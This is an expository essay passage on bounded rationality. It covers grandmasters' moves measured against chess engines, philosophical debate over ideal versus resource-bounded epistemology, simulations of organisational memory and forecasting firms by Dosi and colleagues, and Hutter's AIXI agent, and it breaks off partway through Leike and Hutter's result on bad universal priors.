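Researchers can seldom say how far people's decisions fall short of the best ones, though chess comes close to being an exception. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) analysed 106,391 tournament moves made by players of roughly grandmaster strength between 2014 and 2017. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which players usually prepare in advance. They judged the moves against the chess program Stockfish 8, which looked 21 moves ahead and was much stronger than the world champion.

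Even this program cannot find the perfect move in most positions, but it can estimate how large a mistake is. In one game, its evaluation put White ahead by the equivalent of 0.95 pawns if Black made the best move. Black captured with the queen instead, which increased White's lead to 1.14 pawns, so the mistake worsened Black's position by 0.19 pawns.

Comparing people with a much stronger player mostly shows that they are weaker, so the researchers also ran the same program with its search limited to twelve moves ahead, which made it about as strong as the players. This limited engine calculates as well as it can to that fixed depth and is unaffected by fatigue or nerves. The researchers then used the strong engine to evaluate the moves of both the limited engine and the players.

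The players' moves were as good as the limited engine's in 60.2% of cases, better in 17.5% and worse in 22.3%. On a scale that compresses large blunders, the average loss was about 0.04 pawns a move, or about a tenth of a pawn counting only the moves that differed in quality. Better and worse moves nearly balance because the researchers chose the engine's depth to match the players' strength. The circumstances in which players did better or worse are more informative. The figures below compare moves by the same player in the same game and hold the other listed circumstances constant.

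| Circumstance | Moves better than the engine's | Moves worse than the engine's |
|---|---|---|
| Player more than half a pawn ahead | No clear change | 7.9 points more |
| Player more than half a pawn behind | 3.1 points more | 2.5 points fewer |
| One more hour left on the clock | 3.9 points more | 2.5 points fewer |
| Position takes the strong engine ten seconds longer to analyse | 1.2 points more | 1.5 points more |

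Time pressure looks like a real handicap, but the effect of being ahead is harder to judge because, as Strittmatter and colleagues suggest, a player who is ahead may prefer a safer or simpler move. If that move gives up a fifth of a pawn and still wins the game, it is a mistake only by the engine's measure. The engine also scores moves as if the opponent will find the best reply, which may be the wrong assumption against a human.

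The researchers conclude that faster moves differ from the engine's more often and are better, but their estimates support only the second claim. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.2 percentage point increase in how often moves differed in quality from the engine's, with 0.7 points for the better and 1.5 for the worse. Players probably think longest when they are least sure what to do, so this doesn't mean that thinking makes them play worse.

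The 17.5% of better moves also do not show that people can beat bounded optimality. The limited engine looks equally far ahead in every position, whereas a grandmaster recognises some positions at a glance and calculates deeply in others. Her limits differ from the engine's, and she may have a better way of working within them.

### Which limits count

Philosophers disagree about whether the ideal should govern what people believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a common view that real people ought to come as close as they can to the standard set by ideal agents. On this view, a careful adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency is more rational than a child who checks few, although neither can check them all. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that a brute-force check of 140 independent beliefs has to cover 2¹⁴⁰ combinations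 of true and false, about 1.4 × 10⁴², which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

Thorstad defends a different approach, starting from an analogy with action. Nobody is obliged to lift a five-ton boulder, and even someone who could walk from Oxford to London may be irrational to do so when there is a train. He thinks limited mental abilities, and the time and effort of using them, matter in the same way. He also argues that philosophers should assess how people inquire at least as much as the beliefs they end up with. In his view, heuristics are often the rational way to inquire, depending on the environment, and many violations of traditional norms result from rational inquiry by people with limited abilities.

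Defenders of the ideal can answer that a standard may be correct even if someone can't meet it. In an example based on work by Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, a mother has evidence showing that her son committed a crime, but she is psychologically unable to believe it. Many people would still say her evidence justifies believing it. This is plausible, but it concerns what the evidence supports. Her limits may well affect the separate questions of whether she is to blame for her belief and what she should do next.

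In "Why Ideal Epistemology?" (2022), the philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the study of what agents without human limits should believe. One of her objections to the alternative is that it has no principled way to decide which limits to take into account. As Thorstad reports, she lists some limits that seem to lower the standard for rationality, such as slow processing and limited memory, and others that do not, such as unreliable heuristics, delusional reasoning and overestimating one's own driving ability. All of these are facts about how people's minds work, and if bounded rationality excused all of them, nobody would ever be irrational.

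Thorstad replies that we should hold fixed a person's *cognitive architecture*, the parts of the mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of working memory but not the beliefs that happen to be in it. A bad driver's architecture would allow him to reason his way to a more modest opinion of his driving, so he has no excuse for his overconfidence.

This sorts most of Carr's list correctly, but Thorstad's reason for drawing the line there does not fully justify it. He says we cannot change our architecture at the moment of choice. Many people cannot drop an ingrained way of reasoning at that moment either, though they might unlearn it over several years. How much a person can change therefore depends on how long she has. This is harmless for advice, because an adviser can ask what her client can change before the decision is due. It is a problem for anyone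 who wants a single verdict on whether the client is rational, which is what Carr's objection was about.

### Getting closer to coherence

In "Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?" (2018), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel asked whether people who cannot be perfectly coherent still benefit from becoming more coherent. They considered two supposed benefits of coherence. Coherent beliefs protect an agent from bets that lose money whatever happens, and for any incoherent set of beliefs there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens. Earlier work had suggested that agents could gain each benefit gradually. De Bona and Staffel showed that agents can gain both together if they approach coherence in a certain way.

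Suppose that Carla has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 that it will not. These add up to 1.2. If she will pay 80 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and 40 cents for one worth €1 if it doesn't, she spends €1.20 to get back €1. To measure her accuracy, let *a* and *b* be her credences in rain and no rain. Her squared error is

$$(1-a)^2+b^2 \ \text{ if it rains}, \qquad a^2+(1-b)^2 \ \text{ if it does not}$$

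The table compares her beliefs with several alternatives.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Certain loss on the two tickets | Error if it rains | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | €0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | €0.10 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | None | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | None | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | None | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | €0.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

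Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 reduces Carla's error by 0.02 whether or not it rains. Moving halfway gives her three-quarters of that improvement and halves her guaranteed loss, so she benefits from approaching coherence even if she doesn't reach it.

But credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain are just as coherent as 0.7 and 0.3, and if it rains they are far less accurate than the beliefs she started with. She therefore can't tell from coherence alone which way to move. Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in rain between about 0.684 and 0.707 are more accurate than her original beliefs whether or not it rains. To find one, she has to start from her present beliefs and use a measure of accuracy as well as the axioms.

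The guaranteed improvement is also small compared with what she could gain from better evidence. If the chance of rain is 30%, moving to the nearest coherent credences lowers her expected error from 0.76 to 0.74. Dan, who has looked at a weather map, has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.8 in no rain. His credences are incoherent, but his expected error is only 0.43. If Carla's time is limited, she should look at the map before trying to make her credences coherent.

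### When part of the ideal is out of reach

The last row of Carla's table shows that correcting only one credence can make her less accurate. Suppose she can't bring herself to change her credence of 0.4 in no rain. If she lowers her credence in rain to 0.7, its value in the best nearby coherent pair, she halves her certain loss, but her error rises from 0.20 to 0.25 if it rains. The move to 0.7 and 0.3 was safe because she changed both credences.

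Economists have long known a general version of this problem. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the theorem of the second best in 1956. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold at once. If something prevents one of them from holding, it is in general no longer best to satisfy the others, even where that is still possible. Let an agent's payoff be *F*(*x*, *y*), with its maximum at *x*\* and *y*\*. If *x* is stuck at some other value *x̄*, the best *y* has to satisfy

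$$\frac{\partial F(\bar{x},y)}{\partial y}=0$$

This usually gives a different value from *y*\*, unless the effect of *y* on the payoff doesn't depend on *x*.

Suppose a planner underestimates how long building jobs take by 20%, then adds a quarter to every estimate because her old boss did. She expects a 100-day job to take 80 days and reports 100. An ideal planner would report what she believes. If a consultant persuades this planner to do the same without curing her optimism, she will be more like the ideal but a worse planner, because her estimate for the 100-day job will be 20 days short.

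Imitating the ideal can be even more dangerous in logic and arithmetic. An ideal agent is certain of every correct sum. Suppose a bookkeeper gets one sum in ten wrong. If she imitates the ideal by being certain of her answers, she will accept a bet that pays €1 if her answer is right and costs her €100 if it is wrong. On average she loses €9.10 each time. She should be about 90% confident in her answers, which an ideal agent would never be. The philosopher Marc-Kevin Daoust has raised a related difficulty for approximating the ideal in general. A limited person may have information that her ideal counterpart could not have, such as her own record of mistakes, so she cannot ask what that counterpart would believe in her place.

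Thorstad thinks Robert Pasnau's more modest ideal is still misleading. Pasnau proposes to begin with the most perfect state that beings like us could reach, and then ask how much of it we can reasonably demand in ordinary life. But people can survey most of what they remember about trees, so the most perfect judgement about trees would presumably draw on most of those memories. A judgement from a single sample is then about as far from perfect as possible, yet it may be the best one to make when time is short. Thorstad prefers to start with a standard, such as accuracy, and ask which of the methods a person can actually use best meets that standard.

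The second-best theorem shows only that a step towards the ideal isn't always an improvement. Approaching the ideal can still help, and in De Bona and Staffel's result it reliably does. An adviser therefore needs either to know which of her client's faults can't be corrected and how they interact, or to test her advice by its results. For example, she could check the planner's next twenty reports against the finished jobs before telling the planner to stop adding a quarter.

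An accurate description of how people think also does not supply this advice by itself. In *Deliberating in the world*, Koomen (2024) argues that both Simon and Gigerenzer treated the efficient use of time and effort as an obvious mark of rationality without explaining why. In his example, Daniel wants a soft, warm sweatshirt and is overwhelmed by the choice in the shop. Satisficing would save him effort, but that is a reason to do it only if he would rather have the time than a better sweatshirt. Following the philosopher Jennifer Morton, Koomen suggests judging such rules as habits, by how well they generally serve a person's ends. He adds that always picking the right heuristic for the situation may be too demanding, so a cruder habit can be better advice.

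Sometimes it is better to relax a limit than to work around it. *Pause before action* (2025) proposes a short wait before answering as a simple, resource-rational aid to judgement. With a spreadsheet, the bookkeeper could justifiably be nearly certain of her sums. The unbounded ideal is useful here even to people who will never reach it, because comparing her results with perfect arithmetic shows how much the spreadsheet is worth. Pothos and Pleskac note that in medicine and law people want the best possible decisions, not just adequate ones. A hospital that knows how much its doctors' errors cost can decide whether to pay for a second opinion.

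## The case for dropping the benchmark, 1991–2026

A hospital can measure the effects of its doctors' errors because a diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong. Dosi and colleagues consider decisions that have no such answer, like how to respond to an unexpected invention. In *Beyond "Bounded Rationality"* they conclude that a theory of behaviour should drop the ideal of perfect rationality, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for judging it.

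The argument goes back to a 1991 paper by Giovanni Dosi and Massimo Egidi. Corno, Dosi and Marengo (2025) summarise its main distinction in *Behaviours and Learning in Complex Evolving Economies*. An agent faces *substantive uncertainty* when its picture of the world is incomplete or wrong. It faces *procedural uncertainty* when it doesn't know how to solve its problem, even if it understands the problem perfectly. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a Rubik's cube still knows the rules and can see every square, so her uncertainty is purely procedural. A manager in an industry full of inventors usually faces both kinds, since she doesn't know what her rivals will invent and therefore doesn't know how to prepare for it.

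The 2018 argument has four steps:

1. A true innovation was on nobody's list of possible events before it happened, so agents in a world with innovations cannot have a complete list.
2. No general procedure exists for drawing correct inferences about a world whose structure the agent doesn't know in advance.
3. In such a world nobody can define the fully rational choice, so nobody can measure how far an actual choice falls short of it.
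4. Researchers should therefore study directly how people and organisations behave, and give up the ideal as a description and as a yardstick.

### Surprises and hard problems

The claim about innovation is nearly true by definition, because an invention that somebody had listed beforehand would not count as a real innovation. How much the claim matters depends on how many business surprises are of this kind. People predicted many new products long before anyone sold them, and were unsure only about when they would arrive and who would buy them, which is uncertainty that probabilities can represent.

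A firm can also add a line to its list for "something we haven't thought of". Suppose one in ten of its past launches ended in a complete surprise, and that otherwise a launch is equally likely to lose €10 million or gain €20 million. If *s* is the average result of a surprise in millions, and the firm values every million equally, the launch is worth

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1\,s = 4.5 + 0.1\,s$$

This is positive as long as *s* is above −45. If the firm's owners have only €40 million to lose, they can decide to go ahead without imagining any surprises. But the calculation assumes that surprises will be about as common as they used to be, and it can't help the owners choose between two launches that differ mainly in the surprises they might lead to. Small worlds therefore cover slightly more decisions than Dosi and colleagues suggest, but not every decision about new products.

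Dosi and colleagues base their claim about procedures on impossibility theorems from the theory of computation. The best known is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A theorem about all problems doesn't rule out excellent procedures for many of them. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and colleagues used computers to show that twenty turns are enough to solve a Rubik's cube from any of its 43 quintillion positions. If someone takes sixty turns where eighteen would do, an observer can measure her shortfall as exactly forty-two turns, despite her procedural uncertainty.

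A question can have an answer that no general procedure will find. Every program either stops or runs for ever, whether or not anybody can tell which. Similarly, every chess position has a best move, and researchers who could not compute it still measured grandmasters' mistakes with the help of a stronger player. When no procedure can find the ideal, it is useless as advice and often hard to use as a measure, but it may still be well defined. Only novelty threatens the definition, because nobody can rank outcomes that are missing from the list. The third step of the argument therefore depends on the first and gets little support from the second.

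### From description to yardstick

Dosi and colleagues concede that researchers can usefully measure an agent's distance from full rationality "in quite a few circumstances", such as Cohen and Bacdayan's card game. But they think the measure may not exist for setting prices and quantities, or for most problems of discovery.

This concession supports dropping the benchmark only where researchers cannot define it. Yet Dosi and colleagues end by calling on theorists to "entirely dispose of" utility maximisation. They argue that people have many motives besides utility, that they very rarely calculate and compare outcomes, and that their decisions seldom resemble the rational ones even when somebody could work those out. These are good reasons to stop describing people as maximisers but poor reasons to stop comparing them with the ideal, just as children's mistakes in adding are no reason to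 give up arithmetic. The last reason even requires the benchmark, since someone must calculate the rational decision before noticing that people decided differently.

Some of their evidence does make the ideal look like the wrong place to start. In the standard theory, an agent forms a picture of its situation, evaluates its options, then chooses and acts. But people often change their preferences and beliefs to suit what they have already done. They also decide differently depending on how they see the problem. In an example from James March, a firm will choose one thing when it thinks about maintaining its profits and another when it thinks about its market share. Dosi and colleagues trace this to the way people form categories. Asked for an example of a bird, most people would think of a sparrow before a penguin, and they may not know how to classify a platypus. Dosi and colleagues think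 this blurring is how mental categories work, rather than a departure from sharp categories. They are probably right, and a researcher can use this to decide which theory of thinking to begin with, but not to determine whether a firm lost money by choosing differently after a change of wording.

They compare using the ideal as a benchmark to interpreting living things by starting from a universe in which all energy has run down. Thermodynamics also offers a comparison that favours keeping the benchmark. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/600, or half, of the heat into work. No real engine reaches this limit, because real engines have friction and must finish each cycle in a reasonable time. Engineers still want to know the limit, since they can use it to see that an engine with 40% efficiency has little left to gain. But they can calculate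 it only because they can measure the two temperatures, and a firm with an unprecedented product has nothing similar to measure.

In the published version of their paper on organisational memory, Dosi and colleagues also object that an economist can always find hidden costs that make behaviour look optimal. Critics of rational models in psychology made the same objection. It applies less to experiments like those on anchoring, because the researchers set the penalties themselves.

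### What an organisation should remember

Studying behaviour directly is easier to recommend than to do. In *A model of cognitive and operational memory of organizations in changing worlds* (2017; working paper 2015), Dosi and colleagues attempt it by simulating organisations that learn rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that".

A street vendor can sell ice cream or soup. The weather may be hot or cold, and it may or may not be payday. On payday she sells more of everything, but only the weather affects which product sells better. The weather is what Dosi and colleagues call a *core* feature, one that can change which action is best. Payday is a non-core feature, which changes the payoffs but not their order. The vendor doesn't know which features are core. She may start with the rule "whatever the weather and the day, sell soup", and over time form more specific ones,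 such as "if it is hot, sell ice cream".

Each rule *i* has a strength *S*ᵢ, which reflects how well it has paid in the past. When several rules fit the situation, each makes a bid:

$$B_i = S_i\left(\beta + (1-\beta)\,\frac{\sigma_i}{N_e}\right)$$

Here *N*ₑ is the number of features in the environment, *σ*ᵢ is the number that the rule mentions, and *β* is between 0 and 1. A lower *β* gives specific rules a greater advantage. The organisation picks a rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids. Suppose *β* is 0.5, the soup rule has a strength of 0.5 and the ice-cream rule has a strength of 0.4. On a hot day their bids are 0.25 and 0.30, so there is a 55% chance that the vendor sells ice cream. The payoff then raises or lowers the strength of the rule she used, and the strength of the other rule falls slightly.

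An organisation creates new rules by altering its successful ones. It may add a condition, remove one or change part of the action. It also forgets. For every rule it keeps an index of use,

$$A_t = \lambda A_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,C_t$$

where *C* is 1 if the organisation used the rule and 0 if it could have but used another. Occasions when the rule didn't fit the situation don't count. Once the index falls below a threshold, the organisation deletes the rule. With *λ* = 0.9, a rule that had been in constant use disappears after sixteen missed chances if the threshold is 0.2, and after twenty-nine if it is 0.05. A high threshold therefore produces a small memory.

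Dosi and colleagues gave their model organisations nine environmental features to observe and five yes-or-no decisions to make, with payoffs from an NK landscape. In a stable world with one core feature, two rules are enough. Organisations with large memories first accumulated almost ten rules, then cut them to the two they needed. Those with medium memories did about as well, so beyond a certain minimum the size of memory hardly mattered. Organisations with small memories did worse because they discarded good general rules before their value had become clear.

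The researchers then added shocks that redrew all the payoffs at regular intervals. The table gives average scores, where 1 means taking the best possible action every time. The last column shows the best result across all memory sizes for organisations that erased their whole memory at each shock.

| Core features | Periods between shocks | Small memory | Medium memory | Large memory | Best result with erasure |
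|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 1 | No shocks | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 | – |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | No shocks | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 | – |
| 6 | 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 6 | No shocks | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.69 | – |

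A larger memory helps when the environment is stable, or when it is fairly simple and shocks are rare. A small memory is better when shocks are frequent, because obsolete rules stay in a large memory and keep winning bids. With six core features, the small memory was better at every interval between shocks that the researchers tried.

Dosi and colleagues conclude that organisations facing frequent shocks benefit from erasing what used to work, but their figures support a narrower claim. Complete erasure gave the best results only at the longest interval, and then only with one core feature or, narrowly, with three. With six core features, it improved results for organisations with medium memories at every interval except the shortest, but for those with large memories at only four of the ten intervals. A small memory without erasure did better at all ten. An organisation that quickly drops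 unused rules can keep the experience that still applies, while one that starts afresh has to learn everything again.

In the more complex landscapes, organisations that faced identical conditions developed different rules, and the differences persisted. They also came to rely on general rules, using one tolerable action in many situations that each had a better one. In the stable world with six core features, they never found the right categories but still scored around 0.7.

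That score itself measures the distance from the ideal. In the published paper, Dosi and colleagues say that even a theorist cannot determine the fully rational behaviour in a moderately complex environment. Yet their program does so in every period, when it compares the organisation's payoff with the highest one attainable. It can do this because five yes-or-no decisions allow only thirty-two actions and because the researchers set the payoffs. They need the ratio only to compare landscapes whose maximum payoffs differ. To test whether a small memory beats a large one in the same landscape, they could have compared the payoffs directly.

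### An economy of forecasters

The organisations in the memory model don't affect one another. Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2020), in *Rational Heuristics?*, simulated a whole economy in which firms do. Some firms invent better machines, with a large element of luck. Others buy the machines, hire workers and make consumer goods, borrowing from banks when they run short of cash. Workers spend everything they earn, so if many firms expect poor sales and hire fewer people, sales will be poor.

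Before each period, a firm that makes consumer goods has to forecast demand for its product. The researchers tried five rules. A *naive* firm expects to sell what it sold last time. An *adaptive* firm corrects its previous forecast by 65% of the error:

$$D^e_t = D^e_{t-1} + 0.65\,(D_{t-1} - D^e_{t-1})$$

where *D* is actual demand and *Dᵉ* is the forecast. Firms that follow trends start from the latest sales and add 40% of the latest change (the weak version) or 130% of it (the strong version). The last rule, *anchor and adjust*, extrapolates from the average of the firm's own growth and that of the economy. The researchers also let firms switch among the five according to how well each had recently predicted.

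The table shows what a firm would forecast if it had expected sales of 100 but achieved 110, after sales of 100 in the previous period, while the economy grew by 2%. The other columns give averages over fifty runs, relative to an economy of naive firms. A crisis is a fall in output of more than 3%. An asterisk marks a difference from the naive economy that is not statistically significant.

| Rule | Forecast in the example | Squared forecast error | Unemployment | Frequency of crises | Volatility of output |
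|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 106.5 | 0.96* | 1.30* | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Weak trend | 114 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.05* | 1.06* |
| Strong trend | 123 | 7.73 | 2.34 | 3.08 | 2.88 |
| Anchor and adjust | 116.6 | 1.32 | 0.89* | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Switching | – | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.95* |

In the naive economy, output grew by 3% a period on average, unemployment was 4.7%, and crises occurred in 6.6% of periods. Growth was about the same under the other rules, except the strong trend rule, which lowered it to 2.9%.

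Dosi and colleagues write in their abstract that neither firms nor the economy do better when firms replace naive forecasts with less naive ones. Their table doesn't fully support this. Adaptive firms forecast about as accurately as naive ones, but their economy had 39% fewer crises. Firms that switched among rules made much larger errors, yet unemployment in their economy was 60% lower. The researchers recall the economist Frank Knight's suggestion that overoptimistic firms help the economy grow by investing more. An error that costs one firm money can benefit others, so more accurate rules aren't necessarily better for the economy.

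The researchers then gave firms a more sophisticated method. An adaptive firm with at least five usable observations of its own sales now estimated the right correction by *recursive least squares*, a regression it updated every period, instead of always correcting by 65%. Forecasts became far worse. Firms using least squares had an average squared error of 0.685, compared with 0.082 for the young firms that still used the fixed correction. Even those young firms did worse than in an economy without least squares, where the average was 0.069.

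The researchers ran several experiments to find the reason. Firms with more data made larger errors, which suggests that old data misled them, although older firms may differ from young ones in other ways. When the researchers required more observations before a firm could use least squares, the share using it fell from 79% to 20% and the economy became steadier. In another experiment, they randomly assigned each firm to one of the two methods once it was old enough, and firms using least squares made up 97% of the smallest tenth by market share.

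Firms could also use least squares more cautiously. In one version, they tested their last twenty-four observations for a *structural break*, meaning a change in the relation they were estimating, and went back to the fixed correction if they found one. In another, they used least squares only if it had forecast better than the fixed correction in the previous period. Here are the results relative to an economy in which every firm uses the fixed correction:

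| When firms use least squares | Squared forecast error | Unemployment | Frequency of crises | Volatility of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever they have enough data | 7.85 | 3.49 | 2.66 | 1.45 |
| Unless they detect a structural break | 3.52 | 1.97 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Only if it did better last period | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The last row comes from multiplying two sets of published ratios, because Dosi and colleagues compare that economy only with the one in the first row. They stress that firms with a choice mostly preferred the simple rule. But about 31% of firms were still using least squares, and the economy did slightly better on every measure in the table than one where no firm could use it. Dosi and colleagues did not test whether these differences are larger than chance would produce. Still, least squares seems to have done harm mainly when firms kept using it after it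 had failed.

They also remark that one sophisticated forecaster among naive ones may gain, even if everyone loses when all firms do the same. This qualification matters because, if it is true, the ideal might still be a good guide for a single firm, even though it harms the economy when every firm follows it. The experiments they describe don't include a lone sophisticated firm. In the randomised experiment, where half the older firms used least squares, that method was a poor choice for the individual firm as well.

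### Averages and drifting signals

A much simpler forecasting problem shows why least squares can do so badly, and whether the ideal is to blame. A forecaster watches a signal *x* and keeps an estimate *m* of its level:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + g_t\,(x_t - m_{t-1})$$

The *gain*, *g*, is the share of each new error that she corrects. If it is 1/*t*, her estimate is the average of everything she has seen, and each new observation matters less than the last. If the gain is constant, the weight on old observations shrinks at a steady rate. The adaptive firms have a constant gain of 0.65, and the naive firms in effect have a gain of 1.

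Suppose the signal stays at 0 for 100 periods and then jumps to 1. The middle column of the table gives each estimate ten periods after the jump. The last column gives the expected squared error of the estimated level after 110 periods if the level instead never changes but every observation contains random noise with a variance of 1.

| Method | Estimate ten periods after the jump (correct answer: 1) | Squared error in the stable, noisy world |
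|---|---|---|
| Average of all observations | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Average of the last 40 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Constant gain of 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.053 |
| Constant gain of 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Latest observation | 1 | 1 |

The methods that adjust fastest after a jump are the least accurate when nothing changes. If noise accompanies the jump, the best method depends on how large the noise is relative to the jump. Ten periods after the jump, the average of all observations is still more accurate than updating with a gain of 0.1 if the standard deviation of the noise is more than about four times the size of the jump. To choose well, a forecaster therefore needs to know both whether her world changes and how large the changes are compared with the noise.

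In 1960 the economist John Muth proved that for one kind of changing world a constant gain is exactly right. Suppose the level takes a random step every period, up or down, and the forecaster sees it with noise added. If *q* is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise, then in the long run the forecast with the smallest expected squared error uses the gain that satisfies

$$\frac{g^2}{1-g} = q$$

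The best gain is 0.1 when *q* is about 0.011, which makes a typical step about a tenth as large as the typical noise. It rises to 0.65 when *q* is about 1.2 and the steps are slightly larger than the noise. As the noise vanishes, the best gain approaches 1 and the naive rule becomes optimal. A forecaster who ignores most of her records may therefore be doing what an ideal agent would do with the same signal. A year later Muth proposed the rational expectations hypothesis, which Dosi and colleagues aim to undermine with their simulation.

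Muth's result doesn't prove that 0.65 is the best gain in the simulated economy, where demand depends on what other firms expect and doesn't drift in the simple way he assumed. Dosi and colleagues took the number from laboratory experiments on how people forecast, and report that other reasonable values gave similar results. But Muth's result does change what the comparison means, because the simple rule that won already discounted old data. The firms using least squares used only the last forty observations and weighted them equally. A natural rival would be least squares with weights that decline steadily with age, which econometricians use when they expect relations to change. The simulations described in the body of the paper don't include it.

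### What each side can keep

Defenders of the ideal can say that the simulation compares a good simple rule with a bad complicated one, because an ideal agent that knew the economy kept changing would not assume that one fixed correction had been right for the last forty periods. Dosi and colleagues concede that agents with unlimited data and very sophisticated methods might do better, but they argue that breaks come too often for any firm to collect enough data in between, and that more complicated models need even longer records.

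They also claim that even they, who know the true model, could not in general forecast a firm's demand better than a firm using a simple rule. They support this with arguments but no experiment, and the claim is too strong if it covers everyone who knows the model. Someone with the program's equations and its exact current state could simulate the next period ten thousand times with different random numbers and average the results. Apart from small sampling error, no other forecast based on that information has a lower expected squared error. The claim is much more plausible for a modeller who, like a firm, has to estimate the state of the economy from its history.

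A researcher could use the ten thousand runs to measure how much accuracy a naive firm gives up, although no firm inside the economy could make a forecast from them. The ideal would then be a good measure but useless as advice. Dosi and colleagues' argument is strongest outside a simulation, where nobody has a program to run again and, if the economy can produce things that nobody has thought of, nobody could write one.

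Their more recent work keeps the argument and the concession almost word for word. Corno and colleagues still hold that full rationality is sometimes a useful yardstick and sometimes undefinable even in principle. They also find it hard to do without, since their list of circumstances in which agents need to learn includes having a limited repertoire of actions compared with what an "omniscient observer" could conceive. In their view, models should be judged against evidence rather than full rationality, and the behaviour in them should not openly conflict with what researchers observe people doing.

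Dosi and colleagues accept that if limits on rationality depend on the problem, the setting and what people have already learned, researchers will end up with long classifications and no general axioms. They compare this to chemistry, where the Greek theory of four elements was elegant but wrong, while modern chemistry was for a long time a clumsy catalogue that worked. They are equally critical of colleagues who assume whatever limits suit their mathematics.

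To decide whether to change her forecasting rule, a manager needs a test like the one Henry Brighton proposed for heuristics, which compares rules by how well they predict, without using the ideal. She could not decide this from a catalogue of what firms do.

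## Artificial agents in worlds larger than themselves, 2000–2026

The designer of a machine needs a target, because there is no behavior to catalogue until the machine is built. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the most explicit one so far, an agent called AIXI. He argued in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

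### An ideal for machines

Hutter designed AIXI for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again, trying to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI doesn't know which world it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. If *h* is everything that has happened so far, AIXI gives each possible action *a* the value

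$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{x}\frac{W(hax)}{W(h)}\Big(r_x+\max_{b}Q(hax,b)\Big),\qquad W(h)=\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

and takes the action with the highest value.

The formula is easier to read from the right. The programs run on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and *ℓ*(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits. Only programs that fit everything AIXI has seen get a weight, which is 2 to the power −*ℓ*(*q*), so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. *W* is the sum of these weights. The rest of the formula describes how AIXI plans. AIXI considers every observation and reward, *x*, that might follow its action, and the probability it gives each one is the share of *W* that belongs to programs predicting it. It then adds the reward *r*ₓ to the value of the best action *b* it could take next, calculated the same way, and so on to the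 end of its life.

The planning alone takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, there are about a trillion ways the next twenty steps could go. The sum over programs is a bigger obstacle, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce its next output, so no computer can run AIXI. At best, a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on a nearly optimal action, but there would be no way to tell when they had settled.

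Hutter also defined a version of AIXI that considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. This version needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps. If *l* is 100, that is about 10³⁰ times the limit for the programs it is supposed to outperform, so it isn't one of those limited agents itself. A much rougher approximation did run, and learned to play Pacman and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) called AIXI a "gold standard" that practical programs should aim for.

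AIXI could also handle the novelty at issue in Dosi and colleagues' argument that nobody can list in advance what an innovative economy might produce. If a computer could simulate that economy, AIXI's list of programs would already include one that generates the unforeseen products. An agent with unlimited computation could in this sense turn any computable large world into a small one, but it would still need to weight the programs sensibly, and it would have to be bigger than any world it might live in.

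### Where the weights come from

A program's length depends on the universal machine, just as a recipe's length depends on the language it is written in. For an agent that only predicts, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which Hutter built, uses the same kind of weights, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors before the evidence corrects the weights. An agent that acts also determines what evidence it gets, and its weights influence how it acts, so the choice of machine can affect the evidence.

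Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this to show how badly AIXI can go wrong. Take any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow. Now imagine a world that looks perfectly normal while the agent obeys the rule, but pays nothing for ever after the first act of disobedience. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they can choose weights such that the most AIXI expects from disobeying is

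$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

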